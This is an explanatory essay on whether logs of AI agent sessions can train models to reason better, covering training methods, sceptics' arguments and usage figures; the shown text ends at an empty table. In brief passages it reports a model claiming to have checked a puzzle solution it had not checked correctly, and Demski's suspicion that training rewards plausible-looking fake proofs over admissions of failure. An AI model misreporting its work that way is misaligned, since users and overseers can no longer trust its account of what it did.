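# Can logs of AI agent usage supply the training data that language models need to reason better?

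## Agent logs, model training and the reasoning gap

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, an editor or a browser. For example, when a user asks it to fix a piece of software, it opens files, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. A usage log stores the user's requests, the model's output, its tool calls, the results of those calls and the user's reactions during the session.

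Language models do worse than people on problems unlike those in their training, and they need far more practice to learn a new kind of task. This shortfall is the reasoning gap. Tests can measure it, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some blame a shortage of the right training data. People now give agents millions of tasks, so usage logs are an obvious place to look for more.

If agent logs are enough to train better reasoning, wider use of agents will improve reasoning by itself, and forecasters can use adoption figures to predict part of AI's progress. Otherwise, businesses could adopt agents for years without narrowing the reasoning gap, and progress would need another source of data or a new method. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects the data for most work outside coding to come only from deployment in the economy. He concludes that a company that automated its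 own AI research would still not quickly get superhuman ability in everything else.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) put much less weight on data. He thought more data would change white-collar work little unless models could also learn on the job, and he gave even odds that they would do so as well as people by 2032. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied under Patel's essay that he gave even odds by the end of 2028. That scenario includes a crude route to learning on the job, in which developers train models further every week, and later every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real work, as usage logs do.

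### One session, line by line

In the invented session below, the user maintains a small program that exports a club's membership list to a spreadsheet. "Environment" means whatever the agent acts on, in this case the files, the terminal and the tests.

| Line | What the log records | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to find out why the export crashes for some members | User |
| 2 | A plan: run the export, read the error, change the code, run the tests | Model |
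| 3 | A tool call that runs the export | Model |
| 4 | An error message: the program tried to format a birth date that does not exist | Environment |
| 5 | An edit that leaves out every member without a birth date | Model |
| 6 | A tool call that runs the tests | Model |
| 7 | The test result: no failures | Environment |
| 8 | A reply that the export now works | Model |
| 9 | A correction: those members must stay in the list, with an empty cell for the date | User |
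| 10 | A second edit, which writes the empty cell | Model |
| 11 | Acceptance of the edit, which the user saves to the project's history | User |

The eleven lines make up a trajectory, the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. A laboratory run also produces a trajectory, but usually without anything like lines 9 and 11.

Real logs have much the same structure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. In these sessions, user prompts alternate with stretches of replies and tool calls. The records also include what each tool returned and, for some sessions, a reasoning trace, the text in which the model works towards an answer before it acts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which adds a second collection of sessions to the *SWE-chat* data, describes the same pattern.

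Baumann and colleagues would class line 9 as a correction, in which the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach. Undoing and refusing the edit would have been a rejection, and complaining that the export still crashed would have been a failure report. For line 11, their collection links each session to the code that the programmer finally saved and marks whether each line of code came from the agent or a person. Companies value this sort of evidence. For example, GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, says it may train on outputs that individual users accept or modify, unless those users have opted out.

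The labels in the right-hand column are harder to assign than the table suggests. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents, discarded 871 of the opening requests in a snapshot of the *SWE-chat* sessions. A language model had written 542 of these and a tool had inserted another 273, but the logs recorded them as the user's words. Only 718 requests from actual users remained. Anyone who wants to train a model on human guidance has to filter out such text first, or the model will learn from machine text labelled as human.

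Lines 7 and 9 conflict. The tests passed because nobody had written one for members without a birth date, and the only evidence of a fault is the user's complaint. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay on who controls such records, argues that coding sessions are unusually rich in this kind of feedback. A dissatisfied search engine user may leave, but someone who needs working software comes back and reports what failed or is too slow.

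The log still lacks the user's reason for the request. Perhaps the treasurer sends out bills from the list, so a missing member would not be billed, but this is not recorded in the eleven lines. *MIMESIS* (2026), a project that trains models to imitate users, notes that ordinary logs record what people write and generally omit why they wrote it. This could be a serious omission in data meant to improve reasoning, and an agent's reasoning trace does not fill the gap because it contains only the model's reasoning, not the user's.

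### How a log could enter training

Developers train a model in stages and could use logs at any of them. Every stage uses text split into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

**Pre-training** comes first and uses by far the most text. The model takes in part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 incurs 2.3. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the AI researcher told Patel that the method is appealing because there is an enormous amount of text and nobody has to think hard about which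 of it to use.

Developers could add a log to that text unchanged. The model would then practise predicting all eleven lines, including the error that follows a command, the bad edit and the complaint that follows it. Next-token prediction trains the model to predict whatever came next, good or bad, unless something in the context marks the difference. Developers can instead train the model to predict only one speaker. In an intermediate stage after pre-training, *MIMESIS* trains a model to predict the human's next message from the dialogue so far, because the aim is to build a simulated user for agents to practise on.

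**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which the model learns to imitate. The arithmetic can stay the same, so the developer's task is to choose the examples. In the invented session, line 5 is a mistake, and the agent has no way to know until line 9 that members without a date had to stay. If a developer cut lines 5 to 9 so that the model imitated a direct path from the error message to the right edit, the example would teach the model to act on knowledge it did not have. The developer could instead keep the whole session and apply the penalty only to the lines worth copying, so that the mistake and the correction serve as context for line 10. That version teaches the useful skill of recovering after a complaint, but not how to get the edit right the first time.

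**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by having it make attempts and adjusting it towards those that earn a higher reward. In the simple form that Sutskever described to Patel, the model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every action, so the model learns nothing until the end. A log could help by supplying the score.

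*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on user interactions. Cursor releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result against a set of tests and releases the new version. One round takes about five hours. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that the data comes from the same model that is being trained. An archive of last year's sessions would be off-policy, and Jackson and colleagues expect that to make an already noisy signal harder to learn from.

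A single score wastes much of what line 9 contains, since the user also explained what to do instead. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use both the score and the explanation. A separate judging model is given each action and what followed it, such as a test result or a user's reply. It scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. In the invented session, the tool call at line 6 would probably get +1 because the tests passed, and the reply at line 8 would get −1 because the user corrected it. If the reaction contains guidance, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, here something like "keep members without a date and leave the cell empty". The model being trained then recomputes its token probabilities with the hint in its context, and training moves the probabilities it produces without the hint towards these. Wang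 and colleagues combine scores and hints because scores are available at almost every step but hints only at some.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) sets out a method that needs no separate hint. In its example a user asks for a yes or a no to the question whether water is wet, and then has to complain that yes or no was all they wanted. The method compares the probability of each token in the original answer before and after the model has seen the complaint:

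log π(token | conversation, complaint) − log π(token | conversation)

Here π is the model's probability for a token, which also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the first word of a long explanation had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.1 after it. The difference of the natural logarithms is −1.79, so training makes that word less likely in future. If the complaint raises a token's probability, training makes that token more likely. The method depends on the model already being able to interpret the complaint. It trains the model to do without help what it can already do with help, but it is less clear whether it can also produce abilities the model lacked altogether.

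### Three readings of the reasoning gap

People who complain that language models reason poorly may mean different things, and logs could help with one problem but not another.

One complaint is that models make errors on simple but unfamiliar problems. Sutskever gave Patel the example of a user who reports a bug. The model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the user reports that one, the model brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with how well the same models do on difficult tests. One explanation he offered is that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with those tests in mind, while the models generalise badly beyond what they have practised. Logs could help with such errors in two ways. They might happen to contain the unfamiliar problem, in which case training on them would make it familiar. Or training on them might produce transfer,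 which is improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks. Only transfer would mean that the model reasons better about problems it has not met.

Another complaint is that models lose direction in long tasks. Compounding errors explain some of this. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p* to the power *t*. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance drops below one half after about 69 steps; at 99.9%, after about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether anything else contributes. In its experiment, models receive a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a list of common words. They are then given a word at each turn and asked for the running total. They only have to carry out a plan they are given, so the task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

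The models still failed as the task went on, and their accuracy at each step also fell, which the simple formula does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the history the models saw so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made next. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that produce a reasoning trace before answering largely avoided the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) divides the problem further into recognising repeated items, processing each step and keeping count, and reports that the count stays accurate when the model writes it out explicitly.

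Something similar happens in conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulates users who reveal a task piece by piece. Models guess at the missing pieces, commit to an early answer and fail to recover. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the model's earlier replies restores part of the lost performance, since a detail invented in one turn can otherwise persist through several more.

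Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because of misunderstandings between user and model, not a lack of ability. They reduce these misunderstandings with an intermediary program that uses past interactions to rewrite vague requests as explicit instructions. If they are right, usage logs could help with this problem by showing what users tend to mean, even if the model's reasoning did not improve. The running-total experiment is harder to explain this way because its instructions were unambiguous.

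The remaining complaint is that models need too much practice to learn something new. Sutskever asked Patel to imagine one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said today's models are like the first, but even more so. He also pointed out that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text used in pre-training and knows far less than a model, but understands what they do know more deeply.

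More logs do not obviously change this, because they supply more examples without reducing the number a model needs. Patel describes writing essays with a model that starts to make good suggestions after he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but loses that improvement by the next session, even though the log still contains his corrections. In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the difference between how people and models learn one of degree. On his account, people at work notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does, but they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each case. He expected developers to get round the weakness partly by using more data, since a model can learn a job once, from more data than any person could take in, and then do it in many copies. Logs could supply some of that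 data, but a model would still need as much practice for each new job.

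## The argument that missing data limits reasoning

The case for training on agent logs has four steps:

1. Language models do well on problems close to examples in their training data and badly on problems far from any example.
2. Text on the web mostly records conclusions and finished work. It seldom records the thinking, or the long series of actions, behind them.
3. Agent sessions record those actions in order, along with their results.
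4. So a model trained on enough agent sessions would reason well about many more problems, and the reasoning gap would close.

Enthusiasts and sceptics largely agree that models do best near their training examples. They disagree about whether enough examples would therefore make models reason better. The argument that they would rests on an unstated assumption that models fail because they lack examples, not because they learn too little from each one. If "enough" means an example of every variation of every task, ordinary use will never supply it, though it might supply millions of sessions on common tasks.

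### What the written record leaves out

A finished spreadsheet shows what an analyst concluded but not how the analyst got there. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the fullest treatment of the subject by forecasters, uses a similar example to distinguish three kinds of data shortage. A developer may have too few examples of a familiar kind (quantity), examples that show a skill done badly (quality), or no examples of the skill at all (coverage). Another million finished spreadsheets would add quantity but not coverage, which requires a record of someone building one.

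AI companies spend money as though the shortage of coverage were real. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and that companies that sell training data have moved from crowdsourced work towards credentialed experts. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, puts the spending on such experts in the billions of dollars. Millidge argued that if developers have to buy examples for each skill separately, the models still lack the core of human learning, and he moved his forecast for human-level AI slightly later.

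Some of the missing data was never written down. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala gives models a sliding puzzle in which six named pieces on a three-by-three board have to reach a new arrangement in the fewest moves. One reader tried it under roughly the same conditions as a model, typing out every thought and drawing no pictures. Before finding the answer, the reader moved a piece into an occupied square, forgot an earlier move and confused the current board with the target. The reader remarked that they would normally have erased these mistakes as too uninteresting to keep. Published solutions contain very little of this trial and error for a model to learn from.

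An agent log records wrong turns, but most of them are the agent's. In the membership-list session, the person wrote a request and a correction and accepted an edit, and the model did everything else. Such a log shows well how a model works and what a user thinks of the result, but it contains little about how a person would have done the job.

Recording people at work would come closer to supplying the missing data. A company that supplies the operating system, browser, email and office programs could in principle store everything a worker does on screen. In technical support, for example, it could store what the technician typed and clicked and whether the customer reported the problem solved. It could then train a model to imitate the successful sessions, try it on a few customers and improve it with reinforcement learning. The recordings still wouldn't capture what the technician was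 thinking, and there will be fewer human sessions to record as people hand this sort of work to agents.

A model's own work may still be useful training data. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, produce long reasoning traces. When such a model reaches a correct answer after many false starts, its developer can cut the false starts and train the next model on the solution that remains. The next model gets further on its first attempt, solves harder problems and produces better examples for training the one after it. Programs that play Go improved through a similar cycle.

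The loop needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which Go has but much office work lacks. The gains might also stop after one jump in test scores, unless the training transfers to very different tasks. This source of data competes with usage logs, because a developer can set the problems itself and needs no users.

### Templates and their price

Thane Ruthenis accepts that models do best near their training examples and that more examples help, but he thinks models need too many of them. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he pictures a model's abilities as separate points in the space of all problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. The points are problems whose solutions appear in the training data, and the neighbourhoods are similar problems that the model can also solve. He adapted this image from another sceptic, Cole Wyeth. He thinks models seem to generalise much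 further than this mainly because people have a poor idea of what the data contains.

In a passage that Sotala quotes, Ruthenis calls the stored problems templates. He says a model retrieves the closest template and fills in the details, whereas a person builds a new picture of the actual problem and corrects it until it fits. He compares the person's method to colouring in a shape with a pencil, and the model's to covering it with ready-made paper cut-outs. Enough cut-outs would cover any shape almost exactly, but a more complicated outline needs far more of them. He therefore accepts that a large enough store of examples would eventually make models as reliable as people, but thinks this approach would be extremely inefficient.

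Whether he is right depends on how much a model can generalize from each example. Suppose one kind of task varies in ten independent ways, with five options for each, giving 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A model that has to see every combination needs millions of sessions for this one kind of task, while a model that can learn each option separately and combine them might need only five, since each session shows ten of the 50 options. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the value of logs depends heavily on where.

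Some evidence supports an intermediate position. Sotala cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on logic puzzles. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but struggled with slight variations, as we would expect if they relied on templates. However, the training also consistently improved their performance on new puzzles, so they had learned more than the individual solutions.

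Sotala's own examples suggest that many failures have little to do with missing information. Claude 3.7, using extended thinking, claimed to have checked its solution to the sliding puzzle several times, although pieces vanished from its board and reappeared. Four other models each moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves. The minimum is 15, because each move shifts one piece by one square and the pieces start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, a total of 15.

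Sotala then asked Claude how it would approach such puzzles in general, before showing it the board. Claude described a suitable search algorithm, and once it had the board, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. So its training had already supplied the method, but it had failed to use it unprompted. More documents explaining search algorithms would not obviously have helped.

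Sotala found similar lapses in fiction. Claude had two federal agents with police powers pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, when they could have used their own authority. In another story, a character left an item in her jacket, put the jacket in a closet and later touched the item in her pocket. Sotala expects that a little training would fix any one of these errors, but he also thinks the models must already have trained on many similar tasks. If he is right, training on a log in which a user complains about the jacket would teach a model to keep track of jackets, but it would help less with other objects and perhaps not at all with errors like the one about the federal agents.

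People picked out these failures by hand, mostly from models available in early 2025, so they don't measure how often models fail. Readers soon reported that o1 and the newly released o4-mini could solve the puzzle. Still, the pattern outlasted those models. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025) says that every newly released model falls for some simple trick riddle. A person solves such a riddle in a minute or so, while the research organisation METR had found models completing ever longer tasks. If success depended only on a task's length, models should have stopped failing these riddles long before.

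### Learning on the job

Patel's objection concerns work that no dataset covers. He describes a dinner at which a biologist told an AI researcher that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply misses why employers value people. A laboratory wants someone who can learn its way of preparing slides, and then its next unusual task, from a few remarks, without having to build a training pipeline for each.

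In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel poses a dilemma for developers who buy environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He grants that it makes sense to teach a model common tools such as browsers and terminals once, during training, which partly answers the dilemma. But he doubts that the same approach can supply the company-specific knowledge he thinks most jobs need. Usage logs look more useful for common tools, where thousands of users leave overlapping records, than for the needs of a particular workplace, such as a laboratory with its own slides.

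Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people supports the same conclusion. If a model learns little from each example, logs help in proportion to how many there are, and most company-specific tasks will have few.

Patel does expect deployment to matter a great deal once models can learn from it. Millidge suggested to him that specialised agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. Each agent would combine the knowledge for its job with what AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called "the cognitive core". This is close to training on usage logs, except that the agents would already have learned something before the central model trained on their records.

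Even then, Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand agents that work as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would meet anything important that all the others had missed. He suggests the gains might follow a power law in the number of agents, so each further gain of the same proportion would need several times as many agents as the last. He also thinks earlier predictions that user data would give one company a runaway lead have not come true, because the leading companies are still close together.

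Greenblatt points out that a model can learn a job once and then do it in many copies. A reader replied under the essay that the copies can also gather the data. With tens of thousands of them at work, a company could train a model for a job faster than a person could learn it, even if the model needed a thousand times as much data. The reader allowed an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. The laboratory's slides are a similar exception.

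### Raising the limit by changing the training

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, once argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around human level. In a written debate with Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi replied that this would not be odd, because people wrote most of the data. Demski accepted the point and looked for ways around it.

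Next-token prediction can at best teach a model to do what people can supply a lot of data for. Training on human ratings can go further, because people can recognise a better answer than they could write. Automatic checks can go further still, because an attempt can pass a test using a method that no person has demonstrated. When a user accepts an edit that they could not have written, the usage log records a rating of work beyond the user's skill. That rating is only as reliable as the user's judgement, and users accept bad edits too.

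Demski also cites an experiment that fits badly with the strictest version of the template picture. Researchers trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write the function's code. The examples did not contain the code, so the models must have worked it out.

Demski agrees with Tsvi, though, that models did poorly on new problems. When he discussed category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, with a model, it explained the textbook material well but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly new. He compares this to students who have memorised the textbook but done none of the exercises. He suspected that the mistakes arise because developers train models to satisfy the user's request, so a model that cannot prove a theorem produces something that looks like a proof when it should admit that it failed. Logs are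 full of attempted exercises, which might help if models only lacked practice, but more worked examples would not fix the problem if training kept rewarding fake proofs.

Tsvi does not think that examples are the main thing language models lack. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and most of which people have not rediscovered. He argues that children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it, while language models adopt the finished concept. Giving models more finished concepts, or more logs of finished sessions, would not remove that difference. Training in which models make their own attempts might remove it.

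Someone at an earlier live discussion between the two compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, because critics name a weakness and Demski suggests a fix, but nobody has reason to think the list of weaknesses is complete. Demski replied that this is fatal for AI safety, where the first missed problem may kill everyone, but harmless for progress in ability, because developers can keep trying. He added that models need not match people everywhere to speed up AI research, and that faster research could deal with the remaining weaknesses. Usage logs suit this approach because every complaint in them points to a weakness. Whether the approach is practical depends on how much each fix helps with other problems.

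Sotala changed his mind on this question. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not alter the overall picture, because a longer line of thought only gives a model more room for errors it cannot catch. A commenter replied that earlier models had received no feedback on this kind of mistake, and that training with long reasoning traces could provide it. Sotala then imagined how that would work. A model could compare its answer with each instruction in turn, consider a question from the opposite side, or keep checking whether anything it had written contradicted something earlier. He realised that a few general habits like these might catch nearly all the failures he had listed, and lowered his confidence to 30% at most.

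His revision weakens the claim that each failure needs its own examples, but it does little to strengthen the case for usage logs. If models reason poorly because they lack a habit of checking, they could learn it from problems with known answers, and they might need variety more than volume.

It is also hard to tell a model that cannot do something from one that does it unreliably. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. It repeats a suggestion by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that apparent failures of reasoning may just be small error rates compounding over many steps.

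The post cites puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks as evidence against this. Larger models did better on them, but when researchers disguised the puzzles by changing the words, even the largest models scored almost nothing, as if they had been relying on familiar examples. The disguise was rather unfair, since it included statements about one object "feasting" another and strings of random characters, which would have confused people too. According to a later edit to the post, o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and this should make readers significantly more inclined to think that language models can reason in general.

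Other sceptics have changed their views further. One bet that the length of tasks models could complete would level off before eight hours, lost when METR scored Claude Opus 4.6, and now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) records a similar surprise. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a wider swing, in which scepticism during 2025 gave way in early 2026 to many experts suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly improve AI. These people had underrated what developers could achieve with current methods. Their change of mind does not show whether better data or better training was responsible for the progress.

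### If the learner improves first

Forethought accepts much of the missing-data argument for present models but rejects it for later ones. It expects models to match people at AI research first. They would then improve AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware, in what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, before learning the other jobs in the economy.

It argues that a shortage of data could cause real delay in the period before models match human researchers. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from more pre-training. Models have plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research taste, meaning a sense of which experiments are worth running. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over only modestly from one kind of task to another. If that continues, developers may have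 to produce separate data for most parts of AI research, by recording researchers' screens or building practice environments. Agent logs would be most valuable during this period.

Forethought then considers the objection that automating every job would require millions of trajectories for each one, which would take years or decades to collect. It answers that automated researchers would first find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. It distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same method, AlphaZero, can master either game. Similarly, the transformer, the network design behind language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. A better learning method found on digital tasks would therefore probably work on other tasks too.

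A related objection is that AI progress has depended on exponential growth in training data, which cannot continue. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so an explosion driven by software does not need that growth. But Forethought also finds it quite plausible that a large fraction of the measured progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, developers have relied partly on the knowledge of human experts, and they will run short of it once models are better than the experts.

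Forethought calls this the human-quality ceiling. Developers can get data below the ceiling by filtering text, paying experts or turning existing software into practice tasks. To go above it, models have to produce examples better than any that people can provide, for instance by spending a long time on a problem and then being trained on the result. Forethought expects this to be slower but still possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

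Forethought argues that the slowdown would not stop progress from accelerating. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each step still takes half as long as the one before. This argument depends on the percentage slowdown staying the same. If good examples become harder to produce with each improvement, the steps could stop getting shorter. Forethought gives more support for the claim that better data is possible than for the claim that it won't become harder to produce.

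New techniques create another problem. Models learned about transformers from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. When AI researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and a few machine-written papers will not be an adequate substitute. Forethought calls the loss of ability a paradigm tax. Developers could make up for the loss by generating a large and varied set of examples or by improving the way models learn, and the problem would go away once models could master new ideas from little material. Logs of researchers' agents might help, as they would be among the first records of anyone using the new technique.

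The last stage most resembles training on usage logs. Forethought calculates that a thousand people in each job, recording their screens and wearing head cameras, could produce about 300 years of experience in four months. That would be ample if models learned as efficiently as people, but far too little if they needed millions of trajectories. For skills specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the person who has them. Many companies would refuse to hand over such records, and Forethought notes that providers currently win business by promising never to train on customers' data. It expects some companies to agree if the AI trained on their data works only for them. Such a deal would protect a company's advantage but would keep its logs from improving anyone else's model.

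The weak point is that systems that learn inefficiently would have to discover efficient learning before most of the job data arrives. Patel finds this very implausible, because people have worked on the problem for most of a century and these systems would lack basic learning abilities that children have. An *AI 2027* co-author argued to him that models that automate most coding could compress many years of ordinary research into a few, even if they learn badly themselves. Forethought says it is unclear how far the training of language models has become more sample-efficient, and it is unsure whether training from scratch will reach the human level. It puts more hope in some combination of routes, including learning within a session and synthetic data, none of which depends mainly on a larger archive of agent sessions.

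### Whether the claim can fail

The claim that more data would fix a model's reasoning is hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure on missing examples. A sceptic who thinks models rely on templates can likewise attribute a success to examples in the training data. Neither can easily check, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. One commenter under Sotala's essay, who had spent about nine months on the question, wrote that nobody seems to have a principled way to decide which problems are new to a system that has absorbed a large share of human knowledge.

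Sotala's position had the same problem in reverse. He announced in advance that success on his tests would not change his mind, since developers might have trained on them. That was reasonable for tests he had just published, but it meant the tests could only support his view. He did say he would change his mind if generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it once had. The blocks puzzles were a better test. Models had failed at a disguised version, and when a newer model did much better at it, the post that had relied on the failure changed its conclusion.

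A fair test of usage logs would fix the training data before anyone saw the results. A developer could train otherwise identical models on increasing numbers of sessions, leave several kinds of task out of all the sessions, and test the models on both the included and the omitted kinds. The test problems would be generated after training so that no solution could have leaked. If scores rose only on the included kinds, the logs would be supplying templates for those tasks. If scores also kept rising on the omitted kinds, that would support the missing-data argument. The developer would also need comparison models given the same amount of extra training on other material, because otherwise an improvement might show only that more training helps.

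Testing the complaint that models need too much practice requires a different measurement. The developer would count how many examples a model needs to learn a new kind of task, then count again after training it on logs of many other kinds. If the number fell steadily, the logs would be making the model a better learner. Patel's objection would still hold if the model gained more skills but needed as many examples to learn each new one.

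A new training method that closed the gap without new data would count against the argument. Demski cites a small precedent in the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the network design and training on the same text more times, they matched the language competence of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on far more text. Language competence is not the same as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but for language competence at least, better methods made up for much of the missing text.

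## How much agent usage is logged and what the logs contain

The usual public measure of AI usage is the number of tokens that models process. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's model APIs, through which other software calls its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. He said the rate had more than quadrupled in a year (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had risen 40% in the latest three months. At 32 billion tokens a minute, the APIs would process about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month.

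In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text exist for training, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Google's APIs would process 300 trillion tokens every six and a half days, but that volume alone does not mean the data shortage is over.

The comparison is misleading, mainly because the traffic contains the same text many times. Each time an agent takes a step, its software sends the model the whole session so far. In the membership-list session, the model processes the error message at line 4 before producing each of lines 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the traffic count includes the message four times, although the log needs to store it only once. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, the log contains *ns* tokens, while the model processes *s* + 2*s* +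 … + *ns* = *sn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 100 steps, the model has processed about 50 times as much text as the log contains.

Baumann and colleagues compared all the tokens that models processed in real sessions, including repeated ones, with the code that users saved. When the agent wrote practically all of the code, the median was 2.7 million tokens per 100 saved lines. If we assume ten tokens per line, the model processed 2,700 tokens for each token of code that the user kept.

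API traffic also includes much that has nothing to do with agents, such as translating documents or sorting emails, and companies count it in different ways. In autumn 2025 Google announced a total of more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all of its AI products. The figure for October 2026 is almost the same but covers only the APIs, which a year earlier were handling less than 350 trillion a month. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* criticized even the older number as mostly reflecting computing effort, not practical use. Epoch AI's estimate, by contrast, discounts low-quality text.

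### What programmers and agents do in a session

Public logs give a better idea of how much data a session adds. The *SWE-chat* sessions come from programmers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves a record of their work with coding agents alongside the code. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public projects with these records, remove personal details and passwords from the sessions, and publish those that the project's licence lets them redistribute. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 projects. By September the dataset covered 707 projects and almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

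Requests for new code make up only 12% of the prompts. Another 18% are requests to explain existing code, and debugging and routine version control account for about 12% each. More than 45% of the agents' tool calls are terminal commands, many of which list files or inspect the project's history. Another 15% open files, and only 14% edit an existing file. A large part of each log therefore describes the state of the user's project.

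To see how much of the agents' code was useful, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in order and labelled each line as old or agent-written. About 59% of the agent-written lines were still there when the user saved the work. Users had deleted about 30%, and the agent itself had rewritten most of the rest. These figures come from the 48% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to the saved code.

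In the April release, only 44% of the agents' code had survived. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supplied 85% of the sessions in April and 69% in September.

If a developer treats surviving code as good examples and deleted code as bad ones, those labels will partly reflect how closely users checked the code. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that users in the first group may have checked less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the mostly agent-written code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote everything. A single rule about how projects refer to outside components accounted for a third of all the weaknesses, so the comparison is weak evidence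 of how serious they were. A model that learned to imitate whatever users accept would still learn some of these weaknesses.

Users' complaints are another possible source of feedback. In Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work in about 46% of their prompts and interrupted it in another 4.5%, so they pushed back in about half of all turns. The definition of pushback is broad enough to include cases where the agent made no mistake. A user who says "actually, let's do X instead" counts as pushing back, even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked.

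A small language model sorted the prompts. Its labels matched those of human experts on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and on the exact type in 67, so training data built from these labels would contain a fair number of errors. A larger model did somewhat better but cost much more because it had to process the whole session up to each prompt.

### A rough estimate in tokens

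The *SWE-chat* totals average out to about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session. They don't show how much of the text came from users, from models and from environments, so the table uses an assumed average length for each kind of entry and scales the result to a million sessions.

| Produced by | Assumed length | Tokens per session | Share | In a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
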